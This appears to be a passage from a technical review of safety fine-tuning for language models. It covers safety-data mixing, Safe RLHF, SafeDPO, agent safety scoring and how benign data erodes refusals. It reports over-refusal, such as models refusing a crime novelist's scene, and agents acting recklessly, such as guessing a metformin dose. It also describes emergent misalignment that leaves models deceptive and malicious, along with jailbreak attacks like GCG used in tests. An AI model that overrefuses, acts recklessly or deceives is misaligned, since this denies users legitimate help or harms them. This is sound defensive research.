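The two teams use "orthogonal" to mean different things. Lambert and colleagues mean that safety data had little effect on other scores. Mou and colleagues mean that LoRA's changes lie in directions that the model's original weights hardly use, which is how they explain why LoRA does little harm to general capability.

The experiments also test different things. A safety dataset can look harmless when researchers remove it from a large mix but damaging when they train a model on it alone. In Tülu 3, about 828,000 other examples taught general skills alongside the safety examples, or more than seven for each safety example. If the safety data pushed the model towards refusing everything, the other data would push it back. In a run on safety data alone, nothing in the training loss penalises a refusal to answer a history question.

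The starting model also matters. Tülu 3's SFT began from a base model that had not yet learned to chat or follow instructions, so most of the data improved it. The chat models from Meta and Alibaba had already been trained extensively, so a few thousand examples written by GPT-4 were more likely to disrupt their existing abilities than to add new ones.

Ettinger and colleagues' trials fall between these two cases. With safety data at up to half of the total, the chat model's general average fell by 2 points. Tülu 3's 12% share of safety data seems to have caused a smaller drop, of 0.6 points or less. The models and tests differ, so these results don't show exactly how the drop depends on the share of safety data, but they are consistent with a larger share causing a larger drop. A direct test would start from one chat model, keep the number of safety examples fixed, and vary only the amount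 of general data, with and without LoRA.

### Why the choice of examples can matter more than the share

Many people who fine-tune an open model want to teach it one new task without losing the safety training it already has. They could mix in the original safety data, but most developers don't release it. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model generate a substitute, an approach called generative replay:

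1. Tell the model that it refused a request on one of 38 topics, such as weapons or privacy, and begin its reply so that it goes on to write out such a request.
2. Have the model answer each of these requests normally.
3. Remove near-duplicates, off-topic requests and text that is unusually predictable or garbled.
4. Check the answers with WildGuard, a safety classifier. Where it flags one as unsafe, tell the model that the request is harmful and keep the refusal it then writes.

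The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU. Fang and colleagues then fine-tuned four chat models on each of five tasks, including maths and medical questions, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. They compared their own examples with two public datasets, BeaverTails and AEGIS. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers on four safety tests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | BeaverTails | AEGIS | Self-generated |
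|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 31.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 42.2 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| Mistral | 37.3 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 12.8 | 13.7 |

Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe than using no safety data, even though Fang and colleagues had removed every answer labelled unsafe. They blame the dataset's poor quality and lack of checking. AEGIS helped three models but harmed OLMo 2. Safety data made up 10% of the mix throughout, so these differences come from the examples themselves.

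OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developers published the original safety data. With that data mixed in, 0.6% of its answers were harmful, about the same as with the self-generated examples.

Nearly all of Llama 3's safety gain came from step 4. When trained on the raw requests and answers, the model gave harmful answers 5.9% of the time, barely better than with no safety data. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%. Lee and colleagues similarly found with ThinkSafe that training on prompts the model already handled safely made it no safer. An example seems to help most when it corrects a mistake the model still makes.

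Unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of the generated data, so Fang and colleagues selected them more often, aiming for half corrected refusals and half ordinary answers. For the two maths tasks, which used 7,168 training examples each, that means roughly 360 corrected refusals.

### Why 30% was worse than 10%

Fang and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in the training data from 0 to 30% for OLMo 2 and Llama 3, and found that 10% was enough to keep the models safe. Larger shares were often worse. As the share approached 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after training on GSM8K, and from 0.6% to 4.5% after training on MATH.

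This is the opposite of what their theory would lead a developer to expect. If $r$ is the share of safety data, training minimises the loss on the new task plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the safety examples, where

$$\lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

They cite an upper limit on how much safety the model can lose. One part of the limit is proportional to $1/\lambda$, and the rest depends on how closely the generated data matches the original safety data. Raising $r$ from 10% to 30% reduces $1/\lambda$ from 9 to 2.3, which lowers the limit. The actual loss can be anywhere below the limit, so the result doesn't disprove the theory, but the theory can't explain the result.

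Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data introduces noise and blurs the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers. A shortage of corrected refusals could also explain the result. At 30%, a maths run needs about 2,150 safety examples, and half of them, nearly 1,100, would be corrected refusals. If Llama 3 had not produced that many unsafe answers, ordinary answers would have filled the gap, and those did little for its safety when Fang and colleagues used the raw data. Testing every percentage of safety data with the same proportion of corrected refusals would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, 10% is a good setting for this method and these models, but not a general rule for safety data.

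Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point. The exception was Mistral, whose accuracy on Winogrande fell from 82% to 73%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points across three runs.

Fang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and one of their examples suggests they should have. Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for someone writing a crime novel, and they present this as a harmful answer of the kind their method replaces with a refusal. Many people would consider the request legitimate. Training a model to refuse it would lower the rate of harmful answers, but none of the scores would measure the loss of help to novelists.

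## Should safety have its own labels and reward?

A refusal to write a murder scene for a crime novel may be safe, but it is unhelpful. A dataset that records only which of two answers is better can't capture both facts, so several training methods label helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

### What a single label loses

Suppose a user writes, "My ex changed the locks and my things are still inside. How do I pick the lock?" Below are three answers, each with separate scores for harm and help. A harm score above zero means the answer is unsafe. The scores are invented, but the example follows the pattern of one in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026).

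| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A. Explains how to pick the lock | 3 | 2 |
| B. "I can't help with that." | 0 | −2 |
| C. Won't explain lock-picking, but describes how to arrange a collection with the police present | 2 | −1 |

Answer A is the most helpful and the most harmful, while B is the least helpful and the safest. An annotator choosing between them must decide how much harm a given amount of help is worth, and another careful annotator may decide differently. Most people would prefer C to both because it is safer than A and more useful than B. A single label records each of these comparisons only as a win for C, so a reward model trained on such labels has to infer whether safety or usefulness decided it. The same ambiguity affects the Self+RM recipe, because its best and worst answers depend on how the reward model ranks them.

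*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem at OpenAI. After training on people's ratings from 1 to 7, a model refused every harmless prompt in the test. The data had too few low-rated refusals of harmless prompts to teach the model that refusing them was a mistake.

### Safe RLHF: maximising help under a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method with separate labels. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

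When annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The two kinds of label also carry different information, as *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced separate labelling, reports that a helpfulness model's scores did not correlate significantly with the safety labels.

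Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings show only which answer is more harmful, so the cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, which set the boundary between the two at zero. Reinforcement learning then used both models:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

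Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer written by the model in training, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. With $d=0$, the average cost must not exceed zero. To solve this, Dai and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\Big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\Big]$$

$J_R$ is the average reward, and $J_C$ is the average cost plus $d$. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on harm. After each training step $k$, it changes according to

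$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed. While the model exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the price rises. Once the model is within the limit, the price falls, and training can concentrate on helpfulness again.

The lock example shows why a fixed weight on harm is hard to choose. If the reward is helpfulness minus the weight times harm, A is the best answer at any weight below 1/3, C between 1/3 and 2, and B above 2. A developer who sets the weight too low gets a model that helps with break-ins, while setting it too high produces a model that refuses everything.

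Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier. In principle, a fixed multiplier close to the adjustable one's final value should reward much the same answers, so part of the advantage of adjusting it may be that researchers don't have to find that value by trial and error.

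Three rounds of this training on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model reduced harmful answers on the test prompts from 53.1% to 2.5%, by human judgement. The final model also beat the original in comparisons of helpfulness. Separate labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the later rounds also added prompts from people who had attacked the latest model. In a closer comparison, which used the first round's answers with a single overall preference, helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

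A limit on the average also permits some harmful answers. With $d=0$, the best policy in the lock example is to give answer A a third of the time and C otherwise. Its average harm is exactly zero, and its average helpfulness is 2.33, compared with 2 for always giving C. Setting $d$ to 1 would rule this policy out, and Dai and colleagues used a stricter limit in their second and third rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. Later methods add such a guarantee or, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leave the model's weights unchanged and apply the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

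### Putting two objectives into DPO

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, adapted DPO to several objectives. Their method, multi-objective DPO, first trains a reward model for one quality, such as harmlessness, and then runs DPO on pairs labelled for the other. If helpfulness has weight $u$ and harmlessness has weight $1-u$, the loss for one pair is

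$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{u}\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) \;-\; \frac{1-u}{u}\,(s_w - s_l)\right)$$

As in ordinary DPO, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the shifts in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers. The new terms, $s_w$ and $s_l$, are the two answers' harmlessness scores. At the ideal solution, $\beta$ times the gap between the shifts equals the weighted difference in reward. In the lock example, A scores 1 point higher than C on helpfulness and 3 points lower on harmlessness. With equal weights the total is −1, so training favours C, even though A is labelled the more helpful answer. With $u=0.9$ the total is +0.6, so training favours A.

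Zhou and colleagues train a series of models with different weights on helpfulness and safety, and let the developer pick one. In their tests, this method balanced the two goals at least as well as reinforcement learning did, with about a third of the computation. But someone still has to choose the weights. Saha and colleagues, who used a version of the method on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, put 99% of the weight on safety.

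### SafeDPO: relabelling the pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, avoid both the weight and the extra models. They treat every unsafe answer as if its reward were minus infinity, so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. An ideal model would then never give an unsafe answer, and would choose among the safe ones by helpfulness. To train towards this, they start with pairs labelled for helpfulness and change them according to the safety labels:

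- If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

In the lock example's helpfulness labels, A beats B, A beats C and C beats B. SafeDPO reverses the two labels that favor A, the lock-picking guide, and keeps the third, which gives the order C, B, A. Annotators have to mark each answer as safe or unsafe but don't have to rank answers by harm.

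Training then uses the DPO loss with a safety margin $m$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) - m\big)$$

The margin applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and it makes the model separate the two further before the loss becomes small. In case A of the burglary example, the margin of 10 that Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments would raise the loss from 0.049 to 7.0. They prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal solution, but real training can fall short of that ideal, and a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

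They compared several methods on the SafeRLHF data, again starting with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. A reward model scored helpfulness on a scale where the starting model is at 0 and the model trained with DPO on the helpfulness labels is at 10.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 45% | |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 10 | 38% | 0% |
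| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 9.1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 76% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 97% | 12.4% |

The four DPO versions drew on the same collection of prompts and answers, so most of the difference between 38% and 97% comes from the labels and how each method used them. Deleting the pairs that reward an unsafe answer helped much less than reversing those pairs.

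SafeDPO was also about 25 times faster to train than Safe RLHF, taking 23 minutes instead of nearly 10 hours. Its main drawback was over-refusal, which was almost four times as common as with Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict rule against unsafe answers, which makes the model cautious about harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

Human judges found less difference between the two methods. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's as safe, and about half of each as helpful.

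### What counts as helpful?

The human judges rated 87% of the starting model's answers as helpful, far more than for either safety method. But GPT-4 rated the starting model much less helpful than SafeDPO, scoring them 4.3 and 8.1 out of 10.

The two evaluations defined helpfulness differently. Kim and colleagues told their human judges to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so detailed instructions for a crime counted as helpful. GPT-4 tended to mark such answers down. When a user asked for the best scams, one model listed eight, and GPT-4 scored that answer 1 or 2 for helpfulness. SafeDPO advised against scams and suggested a side job, and GPT-4 scored its answer between 8 and 10.

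Either definition can be reasonable. The locked-out user may care more about getting their belongings back than about picking a lock, and C serves that purpose better. But a helpfulness score that penalises harm partly measures safety, even if the dataset has a separate column for each, so a developer who uses it may think that safety hasn't reduced helpfulness when it has.

### Rules as a separate safety reward

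Mu and colleagues give safety its own reward without asking people to rank answers by harm. They break the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental", and a language model estimates the probability that each is true. They then add a weighted sum of those probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

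This required the researchers to label 518 answers, which they used to refine the grader's instructions. The table compares three versions of a large OpenAI model. The two safety columns use human judgements.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 75.6% |
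| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 74.4% |

The rules gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal, though not the safest model. Scores on HellaSwag, GPQA and Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, stayed within 2 points across the three versions, despite the large difference in over-refusal. Changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer also traded safety against over-refusal, as changing the share of safety data in a training mix does.

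### Separate scores for agents

In chat, a model can often stay safe by refusing, but an agent can take a harmful action while carrying out a legitimate request. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied this risk with ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but doesn't say how large. In another, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete files.

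One language model acts as the agent, another simulates the results of its actions, and a third scores safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness. The typical scores show that the two qualities can go together:

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
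| Notices missing details and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested did poorly on safety, each averaging below 1.5 with GPT-5 mini as the evaluator, while GPT-5 scored 2.28. The open-weight models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, guessed a new metformin dose and entered it in the patient's record. Developers had already safety-trained the four models that Plaut chose to train further, but whatever the models learned about harmful chat requests had not prepared them for these tasks.

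To build preference pairs, Plaut ran 27 models on all 144 tasks and scored the 3,888 results with two evaluators, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The two results in each pair differed by at least 2 points on the quality being trained, either safety or helpfulness. Plaut then used DPO with LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 in five ways: safety only, helpfulness only, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, and both at once. Each run trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, and the evaluator that scored the test had not labelled the training data. Plaut repeated every run with three random seeds and two values of $\beta$.

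The table averages the results for the four models and two evaluators at $\beta = 0.05$. It also includes GPT-5.1, which Plaut did not train, for comparison. GPT-5.1's scores are from all 144 tasks.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
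| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.35 | 2.54 |

### How much safety survived

Plaut expected helpfulness training to undo most of the safety gains, as similar training had done in studies of chat models. To measure how much survived, Plaut defines persistence as

$$\text{Persist}(S,\beta) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ means safety training, $H$ means helpfulness training, and $S,H$ means safety training followed by helpfulness training, all with the same $\beta$. The ratio is 1 if the later helpfulness training does not reduce safety, and 0 if the model ends up no safer than one trained on helpfulness alone. With the averages in the table, the ratio is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or about 0.84.

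Plaut calculates persistence for each model and then averages, which gives 84% at both values of $\beta$. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, where a value above 100% means safety rose during helpfulness training. When helpfulness training came first, the same calculation gives only 11% and 4%, so the later safety training removed nearly all of the difference in helpfulness.

The 84% may reflect weak helpfulness training more than durable safety. Helpfulness training alone left the average helpfulness score almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22 before. Three of the models gained about 0.1 and Llama lost 0.3. Training that barely improves helpfulness is a mild test of whether safety can survive it. Plaut is sceptical of this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. The experiment also covers only one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models.

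### Seeing the conflict without removing it

Across all the trained models, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness. The changes in the two scores had an $R^2$ of 0.77, or a correlation of about −0.88. Much of this correlation probably comes from the difference between models with and without safety training, since all those with it ended up much safer and less helpful than the rest.

Safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated in the training data ($R^2$ = 0.01), so the labels themselves didn't put the two in conflict. Models such as GPT-5.1 had also supplied examples that were good on both, but even training on both qualities at once didn't teach the smaller models to produce such answers. A single combined score would have made the helpfulness-only and safety-only models look similar, since they averaged 1.84 and 1.94. Separate scores show that the first is reckless and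 the second overcautious, but they don't provide a way to train a model that has the strengths of both.

The joint training was not a strong attempt to do so. For these runs, Plaut averaged the two scores back into a single label and kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2. An ideal answer scores 3 for each quality, so it averages 3. A complete refusal averages 1.5, and a task completed unsafely averages between 1.5 and 2, so neither is far enough below the ideal answer to be paired with it. The training data therefore lacked the two most needed comparisons, which were an ideal answer against a typical refusal and an ideal answer against a typical unsafe completion. The rule also left only 2,093 and 3,580 joint pairs for the two evaluators, compared with more than 10,000 for each single quality. Plaut gives the shortage of data as a possible reason for the poor result.

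A fairer test would keep only pairs in which one answer is clearly better on helpfulness or safety and no worse on the other. An ideal answer, which completes the task safely, would then beat a refusal because it is more helpful, and would beat an answer that completes the task recklessly because it is safer.

### A reward that requires both

OpenAI's experience with chat models suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety training for GPT-5. One model scores each answer's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness on the same scale, and the reward is the product of the two. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful, and a curt refusal gets little. A refusal that includes a reason and a useful alternative, like answer C, can score well because the helpfulness score includes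 indirect help.

Adding safety and helpfulness scores together can hide differences that separate scoring was meant to preserve. An answer with full marks for helpfulness and none for safety has the same total as one with the marks reversed. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, adds the scores before comparing answers to the same prompt. *GDPO* (2026) rescales each score separately before adding them, so more combinations of scores have different totals.

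Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the new method and one with the older approach of rewarding correct refusals. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new version was safer on requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmful ones. Its safe answers were also substantially more helpful. The two versions learned from different example answers as well as different rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores.

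## Can ordinary task data weaken safety?

Training data that has nothing to do with safety can still change how a model answers harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass over each collection, then had GPT-4 judge the models' answers to 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B's chat model. Dolly had a similar effect. A school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor could therefore weaken its refusals without using any harmful examples.

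Some harmless examples weaken safety much more than others. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) selected 100 examples from Alpaca that raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the same Llama model from zero to 71%. Training on 100 random examples gave 13%, and the whole dataset gave 35%. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. Random samples of lists gave 39% and random samples of maths questions gave 56%, so both kinds were riskier than average.

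Format alone can have this effect. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in a random sample as lists, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 55.5%. They suggest that training a model to open with "1." makes it less likely to open with an apology. This would fit the evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

### How gradient attribution works

Researchers can look for risky examples by comparing the changes that each one would make to the model's weights. This is called gradient attribution, and it has three steps:

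1. Calculate the gradient for each training example. The gradient has one number per weight, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the gradient describes the update that the example would cause.
2. Calculate the gradients for a set of unsafe answers to harmful requests, without training on them.
3. Score each training example by how similar its gradient is to those of the unsafe answers, and rank the examples by score.

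The score has a simple justification. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient for a training example $z$, $g(z')$ the gradient for an unsafe answer $z'$, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One training step on $z$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and lowers the loss on the unsafe answer by about

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\;\approx\;\eta\; g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

If the product is positive, learning the harmless example also makes the unsafe answer more likely. He and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length, because otherwise the method would favour short answers. The score is then 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite ways.

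A model with two weights can show how the ranking works. Suppose an unsafe answer to the burglary request has the gradient (0.6, 0.8), and a refusal has (−0.6, 0.8). The second number is the same because both answers are fluent English about burglary, while the first differs because one answer complies and the other refuses. These gradients and the three training examples below are invented.

| Training example | Gradient | Similarity to unsafe answer | Similarity to refusal | Difference |
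|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Essay on home security | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B. Numbered list of picnic ideas | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| C. Polite correction of a user's mistake | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the picnic list lowers the loss on the unsafe answer by about 0.06. One step on the essay lowers it by 0.08, but also lowers the loss on the refusal by the same amount. The essay therefore ranks first by similarity to the unsafe answer alone, but the picnic list ranks first once similarity to the refusal is subtracted.

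He et al. ran into this problem with Alpaca. When they ranked examples only by similarity to unsafe answers, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did about as much damage as the 100 highest-ranked, with attack success rates of 53% and 47%. When they also subtracted the similarity to safe answers, the rates were 4% for the lowest-ranked examples and 67% for the highest-ranked.

Real similarities are also much smaller than those in the table, averaging about 0.05 for lists and −0.04 for random examples. The formula describes a single small step, while training takes many, so researchers have to retrain a model to test a ranking.

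### Removing a fifth of Tülu 3

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used gradient attribution to filter the 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mix. To reduce computation, they calculated compressed gradients for only the last four layers of a small Qwen model, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They compared each example with unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, removed the most similar 20%, and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

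They then trained four models on SafeTulu and on four other versions of the data: the full mix, the mix with a random 20% removed, one filtered by He and colleagues' method, and one filtered by a language-model judge. The judge rated the content of each example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% rated most unsafe.

The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) under GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful prompt so that the model complies. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

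| Model | Full mix | Random removal | Judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. The paper's "up to 22%" improvement is a relative reduction. Qwen's rate fell by 10.7 points from 47.7, which is a 22% drop. The evidence is weakest for the largest model. SafeTulu lowered its rate by 4.7 points, but random removal lowered it by 2, and SafeTulu's 1.7-point lead over the judge is within the margin of error.

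The gains were smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that works towards a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. SafeTulu lowered ActorBreaker's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded more than a third of the time on every model.

Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, also rose from 37.2 to 46.1 with the safety filter. Removing random examples instead raised it to 45.2, so we can't attribute the gain to the filter. The three runs on the full mix varied widely, with a standard error of 7.4 points, and one bad run may have pulled their average down.

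Most other general scores changed little, though some of the three smaller models' scores couldn't have fallen much. Those models scored between 19% and 28% on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, which is about what guessing would give. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 45% is more informative, and it also held steady. Over-refusal remained a serious problem. The models trained on SafeTulu refused between 51% and 67% of the harmless prompts in ORBench, about as many as those trained on the full mix.

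The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two of Tülu 3's own safety datasets, twice its overall rate. One of the removed examples was a one-line refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Reddy and colleagues score examples only by their similarity to unsafe answers and don't subtract their similarity to refusals, so a refusal may score highly just because it answers the same kind of request. The home-security essay in the invented example scores highly for a similar reason.

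When Reddy and colleagues removed 20% of the data, Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate fell from 38.0% to 30.3%, but when they removed 40%, it was 39.0%. Losing too many refusals could explain why the larger cut didn't help. Repeating that cut while keeping all the safety examples would test this explanation.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow flaw leads to broad harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code when users had not asked for it could also give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Comparing the text of a program that sets loose file permissions with advice to rob a bank would not reveal this connection.

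Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients would. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to code from two models that had become misaligned through such training, one from Qwen and one from Mistral. They then measured how similar the gradients of those answers were to the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones.

They report the result as an AUC, which here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. Examples with very different content can therefore push a model's weights in similar directions, although the link was weak for Qwen, where the secure example scored higher about 40% of the time.

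This test would have given little early warning. When run on the models before they were trained on insecure code, it had AUCs of 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, both close to chance. The result also depends on which model is used to calculate the gradients. When the misaligned Qwen model processed Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC was 0.247, meaning the test usually rated secure code as riskier than insecure code. SafeTulu's ranking transferred better, since removing examples selected with a small Qwen model also helped Llama and Olmo. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harm is more indirect, and so more specific to each model.

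### Filtering by conflict and compliance

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also looks for risky examples. It learns a weight for every example by training two copies of a model, one on the task data plus a set of safe answers and the other on the task data alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, learning that example probably conflicts with learning the safe answers, so SEAL lowers its weight. Models trained on the highest-weighted examples beat those trained on random selections, with win rates 8.5% higher for one model and 9.7% higher for another. However, SEAL assumes that the task data may include openly unsafe examples, so these gains don't show how well it handles harmless ones.

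*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies risky training examples using a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. The method averages the activations for answers that comply with harmful requests and for refusals of the same requests, then takes the difference between the two averages as a "compliance direction". It rates an example as risky if the activations for its answer lie much further along that direction than those at the end of the prompt, which stand in for the answer the model would have given.

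They compared several filters by using each to remove the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, then fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the rest with LoRA. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on DirectHarm4, a set of openly harmful requests.

| Filter | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| None | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| He and colleagues' method | 52.0% | 71.5% |
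| SEAL | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% |

All the filters helped, but even after filtering with DataShield, the model gave harmful answers about three to four times as often as before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues report only safety scores for the filtered models, so any loss of usefulness is unknown. The loss could be large, because DataShield tends to rate short answers about a supplied passage as safe and long answers to open-ended questions, which many users want, as risky.

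### Is a small set of bad examples to blame?

Filtering works best if a limited number of examples cause most of the damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary fine-tuning can break refusals even without such examples. They used two gradient methods, each to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set. The attack success rate rose from 6% before fine-tuning to 53% with one set and 67% with the other, compared with 76% for 100 random examples. They conclude that conflicting examples make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it.

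That conclusion depends on how well the rankings identify safe examples. Guo and colleagues' first method ranks examples only by similarity to unsafe answers, an approach that He and colleagues found unreliable. With better rankings, the examples ranked safest did far less harm. Llama 2 had an ASR of 4% after training on He and colleagues' 100 lowest-ranked examples, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1% on DirectHarm4 after training on DataShield's 1,000 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples.

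The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of examples. Guo and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on random Alpaca examples.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | ASR | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 | 83.7 |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 | 75.3 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 | 72.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 | 85.8 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 | 86.2 |

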